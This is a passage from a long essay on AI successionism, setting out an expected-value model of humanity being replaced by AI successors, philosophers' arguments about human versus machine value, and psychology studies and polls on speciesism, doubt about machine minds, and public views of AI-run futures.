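A simple calculation shows where these people disagree. Let a human future be worth 1. Let *p* be the chance that the successors are sentient and live well, and let *V* be the value of their future, compared with the human one, if they do. If they feel nothing or live badly, count their future as zero. The expected value of replacement is then:

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*

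So replacement is better in expectation when *pV* exceeds 1. If we add a fixed weight *h* for human continuity, which counts only if humans carry on, *pV* must exceed 1 + *h*. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| *p* | *V* | *pV* | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1 | *h* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | Keep humans | Keep humans | Keep humans |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | Replace | Replace | Keep humans |
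| 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Replace | Replace | Keep humans |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie | Keep humans | Keep humans |

Suppose Anna and Ben both set *V* at 5 and *h* at 0, but Anna thinks *p* is 0.1 and Ben thinks it is 0.9. Anna would keep humans and Ben would replace them. Their disagreement is about a fact, and a reliable test for machine sentience could end it. Chloe agrees with Ben that *p* is 0.9 but sets *h* at 4, so she would keep humans. No test for sentience would settle her disagreement with Ben, because they differ about loyalty. Anna and Chloe would make the same choice today, but evidence that machines are sentient would change only Anna's.

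The last row is the original choice between equally good futures, where even a tiny *h* decides the outcome. In the row above it, the possible value of the successors' future is large enough to outweigh a 90 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. Someone who finds that reckless can reject the rule of maximising expected value without being loyal to humans.

*V* depends partly on facts, such as how many minds the successors could support, and partly on what makes a life good. If a civilisation replayed one blissful moment forever, Yudkowsky would put *V* close to zero even if he were certain that the bliss was real, while a hedonist might put it at 100. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact and neither had any special loyalty to humans.

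Barnett suspects that many people who say they are worried about *p* and *V* are really relying on *h*. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he grants that an impartial case for delay could rest on doubts about AI consciousness or fears of immense suffering, but thinks the usual case rests on "an implicit speciesist assumption". One way to check is to ask what values of *p* and *V* would change a person's mind. If no values would, the person is either relying on *h* or objecting to something the calculation leaves out.

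Barnett thinks extinction from AI would be bad mainly because people now alive would die, and he rejects giving extra weight to the species. He points out that someone with a large enough *h* would delay a cure for ageing by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die as a result. This is a serious objection to a very large *h*, but not to every positive one.

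The table also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose humans stay in charge, find out whether the successors would live well, and hand over only if they would. With *h* at zero and *V* above 1, waiting is worth *pV* + (1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.5 and *V* is 5, that comes to 3, compared with 2.5 for replacing humanity at once. Even a convinced successionist should therefore wait, provided the delay reduces the expected value by less than 1 − *p* and the evidence arrives. Humans would also have to give up power when the time came, and after holding it for centuries they may not want to.

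The calculation also leaves out killing. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that scientists intercept messages from an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are far more advanced than we are. The right response is clear, unlike in Bernard Williams's story of benevolent visitors, and Alexander bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans. He asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people would be a racist. Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property come before any comparison of civilisations. He adds that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought, so a successor's willingness to use force is also evidence of a low *V*.

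Alexander could accept some successors if they did not replace humans by force. He hopes they would be conscious, as Faggella requires, and would be distinct individuals who cared about art, science and philosophy. He is not confident that AIs would have these traits by default. Physics would be useful even to a paperclip maximiser, but art may come mostly from a human drive to show off, and music may be a by-product of how our brains happen to work.

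### Why trust other humans?

If small differences in values can ruin the future, other humans may be nearly as dangerous as AIs. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful lives inside an experience machine. Yudkowsky offers both futures as examples of lost value. Carlsmith also borrows Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a route through the middle of the network and then split towards opposite ends. Likewise, most moral systems tell us to give to charity and not to rob the poor. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, might prefer it empty.

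Yudkowsky's defenders may hope that humans would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. It is also in tension with Yudkowsky's own reason for distrusting AIs, which is that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so minds that reflect on what they want can end up with many different values. Carlsmith asks which part of that does not apply to humans. Taken to the extreme, the argument would leave you trusting only your present self, since a book or a love affair might change your values.

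Carlsmith doesn't attribute this extreme view to Yudkowsky, and thinks plenty of humans would do much better than paperclips. But his challenge is hard to answer. If value is so fragile that only a near-perfect copy of someone's values will do, most humans fail the test along with the AIs. Some imperfectly aligned AIs might pass a test loose enough to include strangers in other countries. A defender can say that humans have similar enough values to pass because they have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and that AIs do not. That may be true, but it needs evidence about how quickly *V* falls as values diverge.

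Carlsmith suggests thinking less about whose values are perfect and more about the balance of power. People don't ask whether a neighbour would make a good dictator of the universe, because laws and rivals prevent the neighbour from becoming one. But rivalry among AIs alone would not protect people, so Carlsmith thinks those who care about good lives also need some power of their own.

A reader replied that population growth also fills the world with people who don't fully share our values, and that few of us would be better off with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. This is a good answer to anyone who treats every powerful stranger as a threat. But most of the newcomers were children, so older people had years to raise them, and none was vastly more powerful than everyone already here.

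Writers who favour a handover draw a bolder conclusion from the unreliability of human values. An essay from Forethought argues for eventually handing the future to AIs that reflect carefully on morality, since human values will probably change greatly anyway, as Hanson also expects. It adds that on many philosophical views the good is whatever we would want after ideal reflection, and that such AIs might work this out better than we could. One reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that nobody should trust the moral reasoning of a mind that has never faced real pain or the possibility of extinction. That seems too strict, since we don't require judges to have suffered the crimes they try. The harder problem, as with Faggella's successor, is how anyone could check the AIs' conclusions.

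The same essay proposes a deal in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space and AIs pursue the greatest possible value farther away. In the calculation above, the deal would give Chloe her *h* and Ben nearly all of *V*. But both would have to trust the much stronger side to keep its word.

### Whether "our values" is parochial

People often ask Soares why he is so biased towards values that he personally can understand. The question confuses values that humans hold with values that are about humans. Concern for battery hens, for example, is a human value but not a preference for humans. Yudkowsky makes the same point about cosmopolitan values. We may call them universal, but they exist in human brains just as much as the tastes we dismiss as merely human. Anyone who wants the future to improve on the present needs a standard of improvement, and can only get one from their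 own values.

A critic can object that a paperclip maximiser could defend paperclips in the same way. Yudkowsky can admit this without thinking any better of paperclips. His position favours certain values without favouring any kind of mind, and few people think they ought to be impartial between kindness and indifference.

The charge is more damaging when it concerns the details of human values. Suppose a conscious species is happy to sing the same song forever. Calling its future worthless because humans would get bored looks like the provincialism Yudkowsky says he left behind. A defender could instead require only a few essentials, such as sentience, lives that go well for those who live them, and some concern for others. This position is easier to defend than the "detailed reliable inheritance" Yudkowsky demands, but it weakens the case against replacement, because an AI trained on human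 writing is more likely to meet a short list of requirements than a long one.

### Becoming something else

Anyone who cares about values and not species will sometimes prefer a machine to a human descendant. Suppose a woman's mind is copied onto a computer, and the copy still loves her friends and still hates to be bored. If the copy is sentient, then on this view nothing important has been lost. Now suppose her biological great-grandchildren edit out boredom and curiosity and spend their lives in identical bliss. Yudkowsky would consider this a disaster, even though the family line is unbroken. Someone who values kinship might prefer the great-grandchildren to the copy.

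Gradual change makes this harder to judge because no single step looks like a loss. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of its parents' values and never recovers the rest. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, only about 13 per cent of the original values would remain (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Nina Panickssery accepts gradual change if each generation endorses the next, but the first generation might still find the fortieth appalling. As with Hanson's ancient Greeks, the question is whether the first generation would still object on reflection.

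In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, Erik Hoel takes it as an axiom that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself. He is right that our judgments become less reliable as the future grows stranger, but uncertainty about whether a future is good doesn't make it worthless. Hoel would reject the incomprehensible civilisations that Yudkowsky welcomes, even if their members had excellent lives.

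Some people hope that humans will merge with AI and so avoid the choice between being replaced and staying as they are. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default, just as people prefer to carry guns even though surgeons could implant them in their arms. He also thinks the AI would soon do better without its human half. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. People who merged for sentimental reasons might survive as a minority, though competition would not favour them.

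Émile Torres thinks the distinction between replacement and transformation hides how much the two have in common. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism still want a new kind of being to take over from humanity, but want to be among those beings. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company that plans to digitise brains after death. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky asking whether humans might be "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. If such people became digital minds and everyone else died out, Torres argues, humanity would still have gone extinct.

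The quotations don't show that all these people want ordinary humans to disappear. Torres also names Dario Amodei, but his quoted remarks mention uploading only as a possibility that carries risks, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. Still, the objection exposes a gap in the case for keeping values and not the species. Yudkowsky's list of what makes a future good doesn't require any biological humans to remain, so some other principle, such as a right to be left alone, would have to protect people who don't want to be transformed. The dispute also shows that *h* is ambiguous. Someone who sets it at 4 must still decide whether an uploaded grandchild counts as human continuity, which Torres would deny.

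Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial heirs that are further from us than uploads, because nobody's mind would move into them. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn her sick daughter's ways so well that it can take her place. They imagine robots that study particular people, take over their memories as stories, images and sounds, and gradually replace them as humanity dies out. Such robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about us, such as our knowledge and decent behaviour, but might one day restart life from chemicals and so bring back sentient beings.

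If humans are doomed anyway, the heirs only have to be better than an empty future, rather than a human future worth 1. They could therefore be well worth building even if they would be a terrible replacement for a healthy civilisation. Yudkowsky would see little point in heirs who felt nothing, unless they brought sentient life back, because he thinks a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist.

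Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm choose which people to copy and which traits to pass on, because they doubt that humanity could agree in time. They would also leave out antisocial tendencies, though they wonder whether a population of only kind, submissive robots would flourish. If value is fragile, leaving out these tendencies is the most dangerous step in the plan, because the heirs might need a trait that looks like a defect, and no human would be left to restore it.

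## Do people favour humans as such, or doubt that other minds feel?

In the calculation above, Anna wanted to keep humans because she doubted that the successors would be sentient and live well, while Chloe wanted to keep humans because she was loyal to them. Evidence about machines could therefore change only Anna's mind. Psychologists have been trying to find out whether most people are more like Anna or Chloe.

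We can rarely tell these motives apart in everyday life, because nobody has met a non-human that is clearly our equal. Experimenters therefore describe an imaginary animal, alien or robot with the same capacities as a human, and test whether people still prefer the human.

### How little it takes to favour a group

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel set out to find how little it takes to make people favour their own group. He and his colleagues asked Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 to estimate how many dots had flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy privately that he belonged with those who guessed high or those who guessed low, but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group, and he could not give any to himself.

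When the two recipients came from different groups, most boys gave more to the one from their own. In a second experiment, the experimenters told the boys they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Some choices ranged from 7 points for a boy's own group and 1 for the other to 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. The last option gave his own group the most points, but many boys chose one that gave it fewer, apparently to keep the other group from getting ahead.

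Later psychologists suggested that the boys expected their own group to favour them in return. If so, what looks like loyalty is partly a guess about who will cooperate, and people might come to treat a machine that reliably returned favours the same way.

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, suspect that people put humans before other creatures out of the same habit that leads them to favour their own group. People usually favour groups far smaller than humanity, but when they choose between helping a human and a non-human, species becomes the obvious difference. The researchers admit that this is speculative. The boys in Tajfel's experiments were dividing small sums of money, and their choices don't show why anyone wants humans to exist in a thousand years.

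### Measuring the moral circle

The usual measure of a person's moral circle is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016. People place each being on a list in the inner circle of their moral concern (3 points), in the outer circle (2), on the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0). A higher total means a wider circle.

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, gave 283 Americans a version with twelve entries, including a refugee, a murderer, a chicken, an apple tree, a robot and an AI. The average score was about 17 out of a possible 36, which would have required putting all twelve in the inner circle.

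The scale records where people put the robot but not why. One person may leave it outside the circle because she thinks it feels nothing, while another may believe that it suffers and not care. Total scores, which measure how wide a person's circle is, had only a weak correlation (0.16) with how much mind people expected future AIs to have, and no reliable correlation with how much they saw in current ones.

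### A human and a chimpanzee with equal minds

To separate the motives, Caviola and colleagues recruited 2,217 Americans for six studies in which someone could help only one of two individuals. The first study described chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans who solved puzzles for scientists. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all the humans and chimpanzees could feel pain equally. A human and a chimpanzee then caught a deadly disease, and there was only enough medicine for one.

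When the human and the chimpanzee had equally advanced minds, 77 or 78 per cent of participants would save the human, depending on how advanced those minds were. About a fifth thought both choices were equally right, and 2 or 3 per cent chose the chimpanzee. Even when the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 66 per cent chose the human.

Some participants might not have believed what they read, so the researchers asked everyone to rate each individual's mind and capacity for suffering. They excluded 41 people who rated the chimpanzee's mind lower than that of a human at the same level. The pattern stayed the same when they also excluded those who thought the chimpanzee would suffer less. Doubt about the chimpanzee's capacity to suffer therefore can't explain most of the preference in this experiment.

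A follower of Shelly Kagan could still explain this result without speciesism, because an impaired human, unlike a chimpanzee, might have been a person. Study 1b weakens that explanation. It used a hypothetical case in which scientists had enhanced some chimpanzees to the human level or beyond, which would make them persons by Kagan's standard. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, 70 per cent still put the human first and 26.9 per cent had no preference. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, 53.3 per cent put the human first, 17.8 per cent had no preference and 28.9 per cent chose the chimpanzee.

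So capacities mattered, though less than species did, and they mattered more for animals than for humans. In the first study, 48 per cent would save the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 32 per cent would save the more capable of two humans. Most people seem to think that a more capable human has no better claim to medicine than a less capable one, and fewer think the same of chimpanzees.

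Study 2 tested whether ordinary people, like some philosophers, judge an individual by the typical mind of its species. Participants read about invented extraterrestrials called Atlans. Some read that typical Atlans were as mentally advanced as humans, and others read that typical Atlans had much more basic minds. Both versions included a few exceptions, which allowed comparisons between individuals with the same mind from different kinds of species.

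Whether the aliens' species was typically advanced or basic made no reliable difference to people's choices. When the species was as advanced as ours, 55.1 per cent put humans first, 36.4 per cent would flip a coin and 8.6 per cent chose the aliens. When it was basic, 60.2 per cent put humans first. When the alternative was a monkey, 85.3 per cent chose the human. Caviola and colleagues rightly add that these results don't refute the philosophers, who were proposing a justification, not describing public opinion.

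The figures for aliens average four pairings, and in two of these the human and the alien had unequal minds. Neither the 55.1 per cent here nor the 53.3 per cent who preferred a human to a cleverer chimpanzee is reliably more than half in samples of this size. A large share of people put humans first whatever the other creature is like, but these results don't show that most do.

### Whom an alien should save

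A person might save the human because humans are worth more, or because the rescuer is human too. The first version of the swap test separates these reasons by changing the rescuer's species. An alien would save its own kind over a human only if it favoured its own species.

Study 3a described impaired humans and clever chimpanzees trapped in a research building, with one rescuer who could bring food to either group. When participants had to choose, 79 per cent said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60 per cent said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. So most participants allowed chimpanzees some loyalty to their own kind, but less than they expected of humans.

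Study 3b replaced the chimpanzees with Atlans and a second alien species, the Bredlans, and described all the individuals as having equally advanced minds. It is the cleanest test of the six because the minds are strictly equal and no animals are involved.

| Rescuer | Individuals in need | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
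| Atlan | Atlan or human | 40.1% | 46.3% | 13.6% |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |

When a human rescuer has no kin among those in need, almost everyone says the rescuer should flip a coin. When one side includes kin, around half say the rescuer should favour that side, and they say so for aliens nearly as often as for humans. This looks much more like loyalty to kin than a belief that humans are worth more.

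There are signs of that belief too. When those in danger were equals, more people wanted a human to save a human than wanted an Atlan to save an Atlan, and 13.6 per cent thought an Atlan should let its own kind die to save a human. Caviola and colleagues had expected religious participants to favour humans in this absolute way more often, but found no such link. They call this absolute favouritism a bias, but allow that partiality might be justified.

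The study can't show how many individuals are consistent, because different people answered the questions about the human and the Atlan. Some of those who wanted the human to save a human might have objected to an Atlan saving an Atlan.

Results about animals may also be a poor guide to machines. In Study 4, 57 per cent of participants would harm a monkey to help a human, but only 35.1 per cent would harm an Atlan, even though participants thought monkeys and Atlans were about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans. The researchers suspect that people have an extra prejudice against animals as such, though they regard the finding as exploratory. That prejudice would not apply to machines, but people might have a separate prejudice against them.

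### What children do differently

If adults favour humans over other beings of equal capacity, that preference may be innate or may develop with age. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) compared adults with children aged 6 to 10 in the United States and Spain. They told participants a story in which magical snow had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all of them could feel emotions and pain equally. Participants then imagined two sinking boats and could save the passenger of only one.

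The researchers scored each choice as −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and 1 for saving the monkey. When the choice was between a clever person and an equally clever monkey, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14. In Spain the averages were −0.60 and −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries tended to save the monkey, while adults still leaned slightly towards the person.

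Doubt about whether dogs feel probably doesn't explain why adults favour humans more than children do. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier study in which most children aged 5 to 9 chose to save ten dogs over one human, while most adults chose to save one human over a hundred dogs. Yet the children and adults held similar views about how much dogs and humans feel.

The preference for humans over animals therefore seems to grow stronger with age, at least in these Western samples. Children may learn it from adults who eat meat, or it may develop without much teaching, as many adult traits do. The children may also have shown a love of animals more than an indifference to species, since they grow up with pets and picture books about friendly animals. Neither experiment included an AI, which would not benefit from that affection.

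### Digital people and doubted feelings

Doubt seems to matter much more once the other mind is artificial. In 2024, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine computer simulations of human beings, exact down to the workings of the brain, and told them that these digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants then rated how bad it would be to harm one, from 0 (not at all bad) to 100 (as bad as harming a typical human). The average rating was 44.4 for a digital human and 83.9 for a chimpanzee.

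Many participants evidently rejected the description. On average, they rated a digital human's ability to suffer at 53.7 out of 100, against 87.3 for a chimpanzee, although they thought the digital human would be much more intelligent. Their answers varied widely.

The researchers found that each additional point of believed ability to suffer went with 0.65 more points of concern about harm, and each additional point of intelligence with only 0.12. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap between chimpanzees and digital humans comes from beliefs about their minds:

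0.65 × (87.3 − 53.7) + 0.12 × (57.2 − 76.6) ≈ 19.5

The actual gap was 39.5 points, so these beliefs account for about half of it. Substratism might explain the rest. But survey answers are noisy, and noise makes a link look weaker than it is, so doubt could account for more than half. The researchers think doubt is the main cause, and say separating it from substratism will take more work.

Participants then exchanged four rounds of messages with the chatbot GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to argue to half of them that harming a digital human would be as wrong as harming a biological one, and to make the same case for chimpanzees to the other half. Concern for digital humans rose from 44.4 to 56.9, and belief in their ability to suffer rose from 53.7 to 63.7. Concern for chimpanzees rose by less than four points, perhaps because it had less room to rise.

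The researchers warn that some or much of this change may come from people giving the answer they thought was expected. At the end, participants saw their earlier ratings and could revise them, which may have made the study's purpose fairly obvious. No one had yet checked whether the new opinions lasted.

Even a lasting change wouldn't show that people respond to evidence, because the chatbot offered arguments rather than new findings about machines. A chatbot with the opposite instructions might have talked the same people down to 30. Opinions about digital minds are easy to change at present, probably because few people have thought about them. This gives some hope that people will follow the evidence on machine sentience, but it would also help a company mislead its customers.

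### Robots that pass for people

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, take a less charitable view of this doubt. In one of their six experiments, two of the groups saw the same photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy. The researchers told one group that she was human and the other that she was an advanced robot. On a scale from 0 to 10, people's comfort with shopping there averaged 9.11 in the human group and 5.35 in the robot group. Their ratings of her as having consciousness and a soul averaged 8.60 and 1.68, respectively.

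In another experiment, researchers described the robot as indistinguishable from a human in every way. People still rated the service in its shop lower, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether participants thought the worker was alive and had qualities such as consciousness and empathy. In a further experiment, some participants watched a professor argue that robots could have conscious minds, and others watched one argue the opposite. The first group was more comfortable with robots in shops and restaurants, even though it felt more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines. We would expect these results if people resembled Anna.

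De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny human qualities to robots because it suits them, not because they have assessed the robots rationally. That seems too strong for most of the experiments. A robot that looks and talks exactly like a person might still feel nothing, and many philosophers would hesitate to call it conscious based on a description written for shoppers. Comfort with being served by a robot is also a poor measure of moral concern, since I may prefer a human pharmacist and still think it would be wrong to torture the robot.

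Their evidence that attitude matters, and not only doubt, comes from a questionnaire participants filled in two days before one of the experiments. It asked, for example, whether robots would always count for less than humans. The 65 per cent of participants with the higher scores rated a shop with a perfect robot below one with a human. The other 35 per cent rated the two shops about the same.

Pauketat and Anthis found a similar pattern when they studied what predicts people's attitudes to AIs. Substratism was one of the strongest predictors of leaving AIs out of considerations such as fairness. But one of the statements used to measure substratism was that artificial beings always count for less than humans, which is nearly the same as the attitude it was supposed to predict. People who scored high on substratism also expected future AIs to have less of a mind. A survey taken at one moment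 can't show whether looking down on machines makes people doubt that they have minds, or the reverse.

The same survey offers some evidence that substratism isn't just ordinary prejudice applied to AIs. People who like some groups to dominate others tend to be more speciesist about animals, but this preference correlated only weakly with substratism (0.16). Science fiction fans were more willing to include AIs, perhaps because they had already encountered sympathetic AI characters.

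### What people take as signs of a mind

If people favour humans largely because they doubt that other minds feel, it matters what evidence would reduce that doubt. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 1,163 Americans to compare pairs of artificial beings and say which it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random across eleven features, so the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered by itself.

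A being that acted on moral judgments to a great extent was 24 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that did not act on them at all. Expressing emotions added 22 points, while recognising emotions in others and cooperating with humans each added 18. A human-like body added 16 points compared with no body. Trying to avoid damage, perhaps the nearest trait on the list to a sign of pain, added only 12. Language added 11 points and high intelligence 8. A being built for companionship was chosen more often than one built to work for a business or to entertain.

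People seem to be moved by a machine's resemblance to humans and its good behaviour at least as much as by signs that it suffers. A charming machine that felt nothing would do better on this list than a surly, faceless one that could feel agony. The participants didn't compare machines with humans, so the experiment can't measure favouritism towards our species. It does show that even people who care only about whether a machine feels may judge this by looks and behaviour that are poor evidence of feeling.

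### When doubt is convenient

People can also benefit from doubting that other minds feel. Psychologists have found that people who love animals but eat them ease the conflict by believing the animals have less capable minds. De Freitas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated kangaroos as less capable of suffering when researchers described the animals as food. Caviola and colleagues review other studies in which people were more willing to deny suffering in animals they classed as food than in pets.

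The last experiment in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* looked for the same thing with robots. All 519 participants read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group learned that the robots worked in mines where radiation killed them early. A second group learned that the robots eventually wore out and died, as humans do, and a third learned nothing more.

| What participants learned | Robots' grasp of harm (0–100) | Moral concern for them (0–100) |
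|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| They wear out and die | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| They die early in radioactive mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

The robots were the same in every version, so what they were used for seems to have changed people's beliefs about the robots' minds. This is the best evidence that doubt about machine minds can be motivated, but beliefs shifted by only seven or eight points. People who had heard nothing about mines still rated the robots' grasp of harm below 50, so most of the doubt was there without any such motive.

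Moral concern fell more than belief did, and by the researchers' own analysis the change in belief accounts for only about a quarter to a third of that fall. Participants may also have reasoned that nobody would send robots into deadly mines if the robots minded. That would be more a mistake about employers than self-deception, especially since the participants had nothing to gain from the mines.

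People would have more to gain from denying that AIs feel if the economy ran on artificial labour. A family that relied on a digital nurse and a digital accountant would not want to learn that both were miserable. Someone who has fallen in love with an AI companion, by contrast, badly wants it to have feelings. A belief's convenience doesn't make it false, though. It suits vegetarians to think that plants feel nothing, and this is probably true.

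Motivated doubt makes Anna and Chloe harder to tell apart. Suppose Anna said that a brain simulation would convince her, then asked for other evidence when engineers built one. If she kept doing this, her friends might suspect that she had shared Chloe's loyalty to humans all along.

### From rescues to whole futures

These dilemmas are about individuals who already exist and will die without help. The dispute began with a choice between ten billion human lives and ten billion artificial ones, in which nobody needs rescuing and the group not chosen is never born. Someone who would flip a coin between saving a human and saving an Atlan might still want humanity to continue, because she hopes for grandchildren or wants someone to read her novels. Someone else might save the human without hesitation and still have no objection to a peaceful succession in which nobody is killed. Surveys that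 describe whole futures are a better guide to whether people want humanity to continue.

Saving an Atlan from a fire also doesn't give Atlans control of the Earth, so the rescuer doesn't have to ask whether they would protect what humans value. A participant who saves the human may also be thinking of grieving parents. The experimenters didn't mention parents, and they have no equivalent in a choice between two civilisations.

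The Spanish adults who strongly preferred one clever person to one equally clever monkey slightly favoured the monkeys, at 0.16, when there were five of them. So the extra weight they gave to a human had a limit. This result doesn't give a value for *h*, because humanity continues in the story whichever boat sinks.

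## What the public and AI builders count as a good future

Researchers and pollsters have also asked people to judge whole futures, in questions that don't involve rescuing anyone. To find out how much the end of humanity matters apart from the deaths it would involve, the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the war without survivors would prevent all future generations.

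In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to make a version of this comparison. The three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants counted as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was worse than the difference between the first and second. Other participants read altered versions of the scenario.

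| Version of the catastrophe | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| It kills humans | 23% |
| It kills zebras | 44% |
| It makes humans infertile but kills nobody | 47% |
| It kills humans, and participants are asked to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| It kills humans, and humanity will reach a utopia unless it dies out | 77% |

Most people thought humanity should try to prevent extinction, even though only 23 per cent saw it as uniquely bad. They seem to have been thinking about the people killed, and killing the first 80 per cent of humanity causes four times as many deaths as killing the last 20 per cent. When extinction came through infertility and nobody was killed, twice as many saw it as uniquely bad. This story is the closest to peaceful replacement, although nobody in it chose to be childless and no artificial minds came afterwards.

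The utopia made the biggest difference, so for many people the wish for humanity to continue depends on how good they expect the future to be. That looks more like a wish to protect something good than unconditional loyalty to the species. But the utopia was a human one, and participants weren't asked whether one populated by artificial minds would do instead. Researchers could test this with a version in which artificial minds build the same utopia after humans die out. If the share who found extinction uniquely bad then fell far below 77 per cent, most of them must have cared about good lives, whoever lived them. If it barely changed, they must have wanted the lives to be human, or doubted that the machines' lives would be good.

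Schubert and colleagues also questioned a small group of people who were trying to reduce the risk of extinction. A large majority of them found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Someone who holds this view may accept a future that most people dislike if it makes extinction less likely.

### The futures that AI companies offer

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies would count as success. It chose the sample to represent American adults. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives the main results:

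| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, sees this as a rejection of "AI gone right". She points out that, given estimates of extinction risk like Evan Hubinger's, the companies are asking people to take a serious risk for a future they don't want. If most people prefer the present to that future, no risk of extinction is worth taking to reach it, in their view. But that future might also include cures for cancer and dementia, and Teslo limits her conclusion to the social and economic side of these futures.

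The wording could have affected the answers. Someone who is happy for AI to direct air traffic might still want humans to make "all major decisions", depending on what they count as major. "AI-run" may make people think of a film villain more readily than of a tested, benevolent system that voters can overrule. The two questions about AI being in charge drew negative answers from 67 and 59 per cent of respondents. That gap is well outside the sampling error of about two points for a poll this size, so the phrasing or the choice of answers probably mattered. Respondents may also have doubted that a benevolent AI would stay benevolent. If so, they were rejecting the prediction and might have liked the future it described.

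Wording can make a large difference in polls about the pace of AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken within two weeks of each other in September 2026. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research, and 55 per cent said slow down or stop. Quinnipiac University offered the options of slowing down or stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77 per cent chose one of them. Quinnipiac's wording gave a reason for delay and implied that the delay would end. Other differences between the polls may explain some of the gap, but a majority in both wanted a slower pace.

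The opposition to legal rights is the easiest result to misread as loyalty to humans. In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, an episode of the podcast Exploring Machine Consciousness, the psychologist Lucius Caviola said that only about 23 per cent of the public think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. That leaves 77 per cent, which is enough to account for the 72 per cent who oppose rights in the Blue Rose poll. The two figures come from different surveys, but it is possible that hardly anyone in the poll would deny rights to an AI they believed was conscious.

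Specialists have a very different view. Caviola and a colleague surveyed 67 experts, including philosophers of mind, AI researchers and forecasters. The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that a computer could in principle have conscious experience, with a capacity for welfare at least equal to a human's, and a 50 per cent chance that this would happen by 2050. These figures may be inflated, because people who already believe in digital minds may be more likely to study them. But Caviola said AI researchers recruited through their conference publications gave similar answers. AI developers who read "rights for AI" may therefore imagine a being that could suffer, while most of the public imagine a product.

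### The dispute over handover

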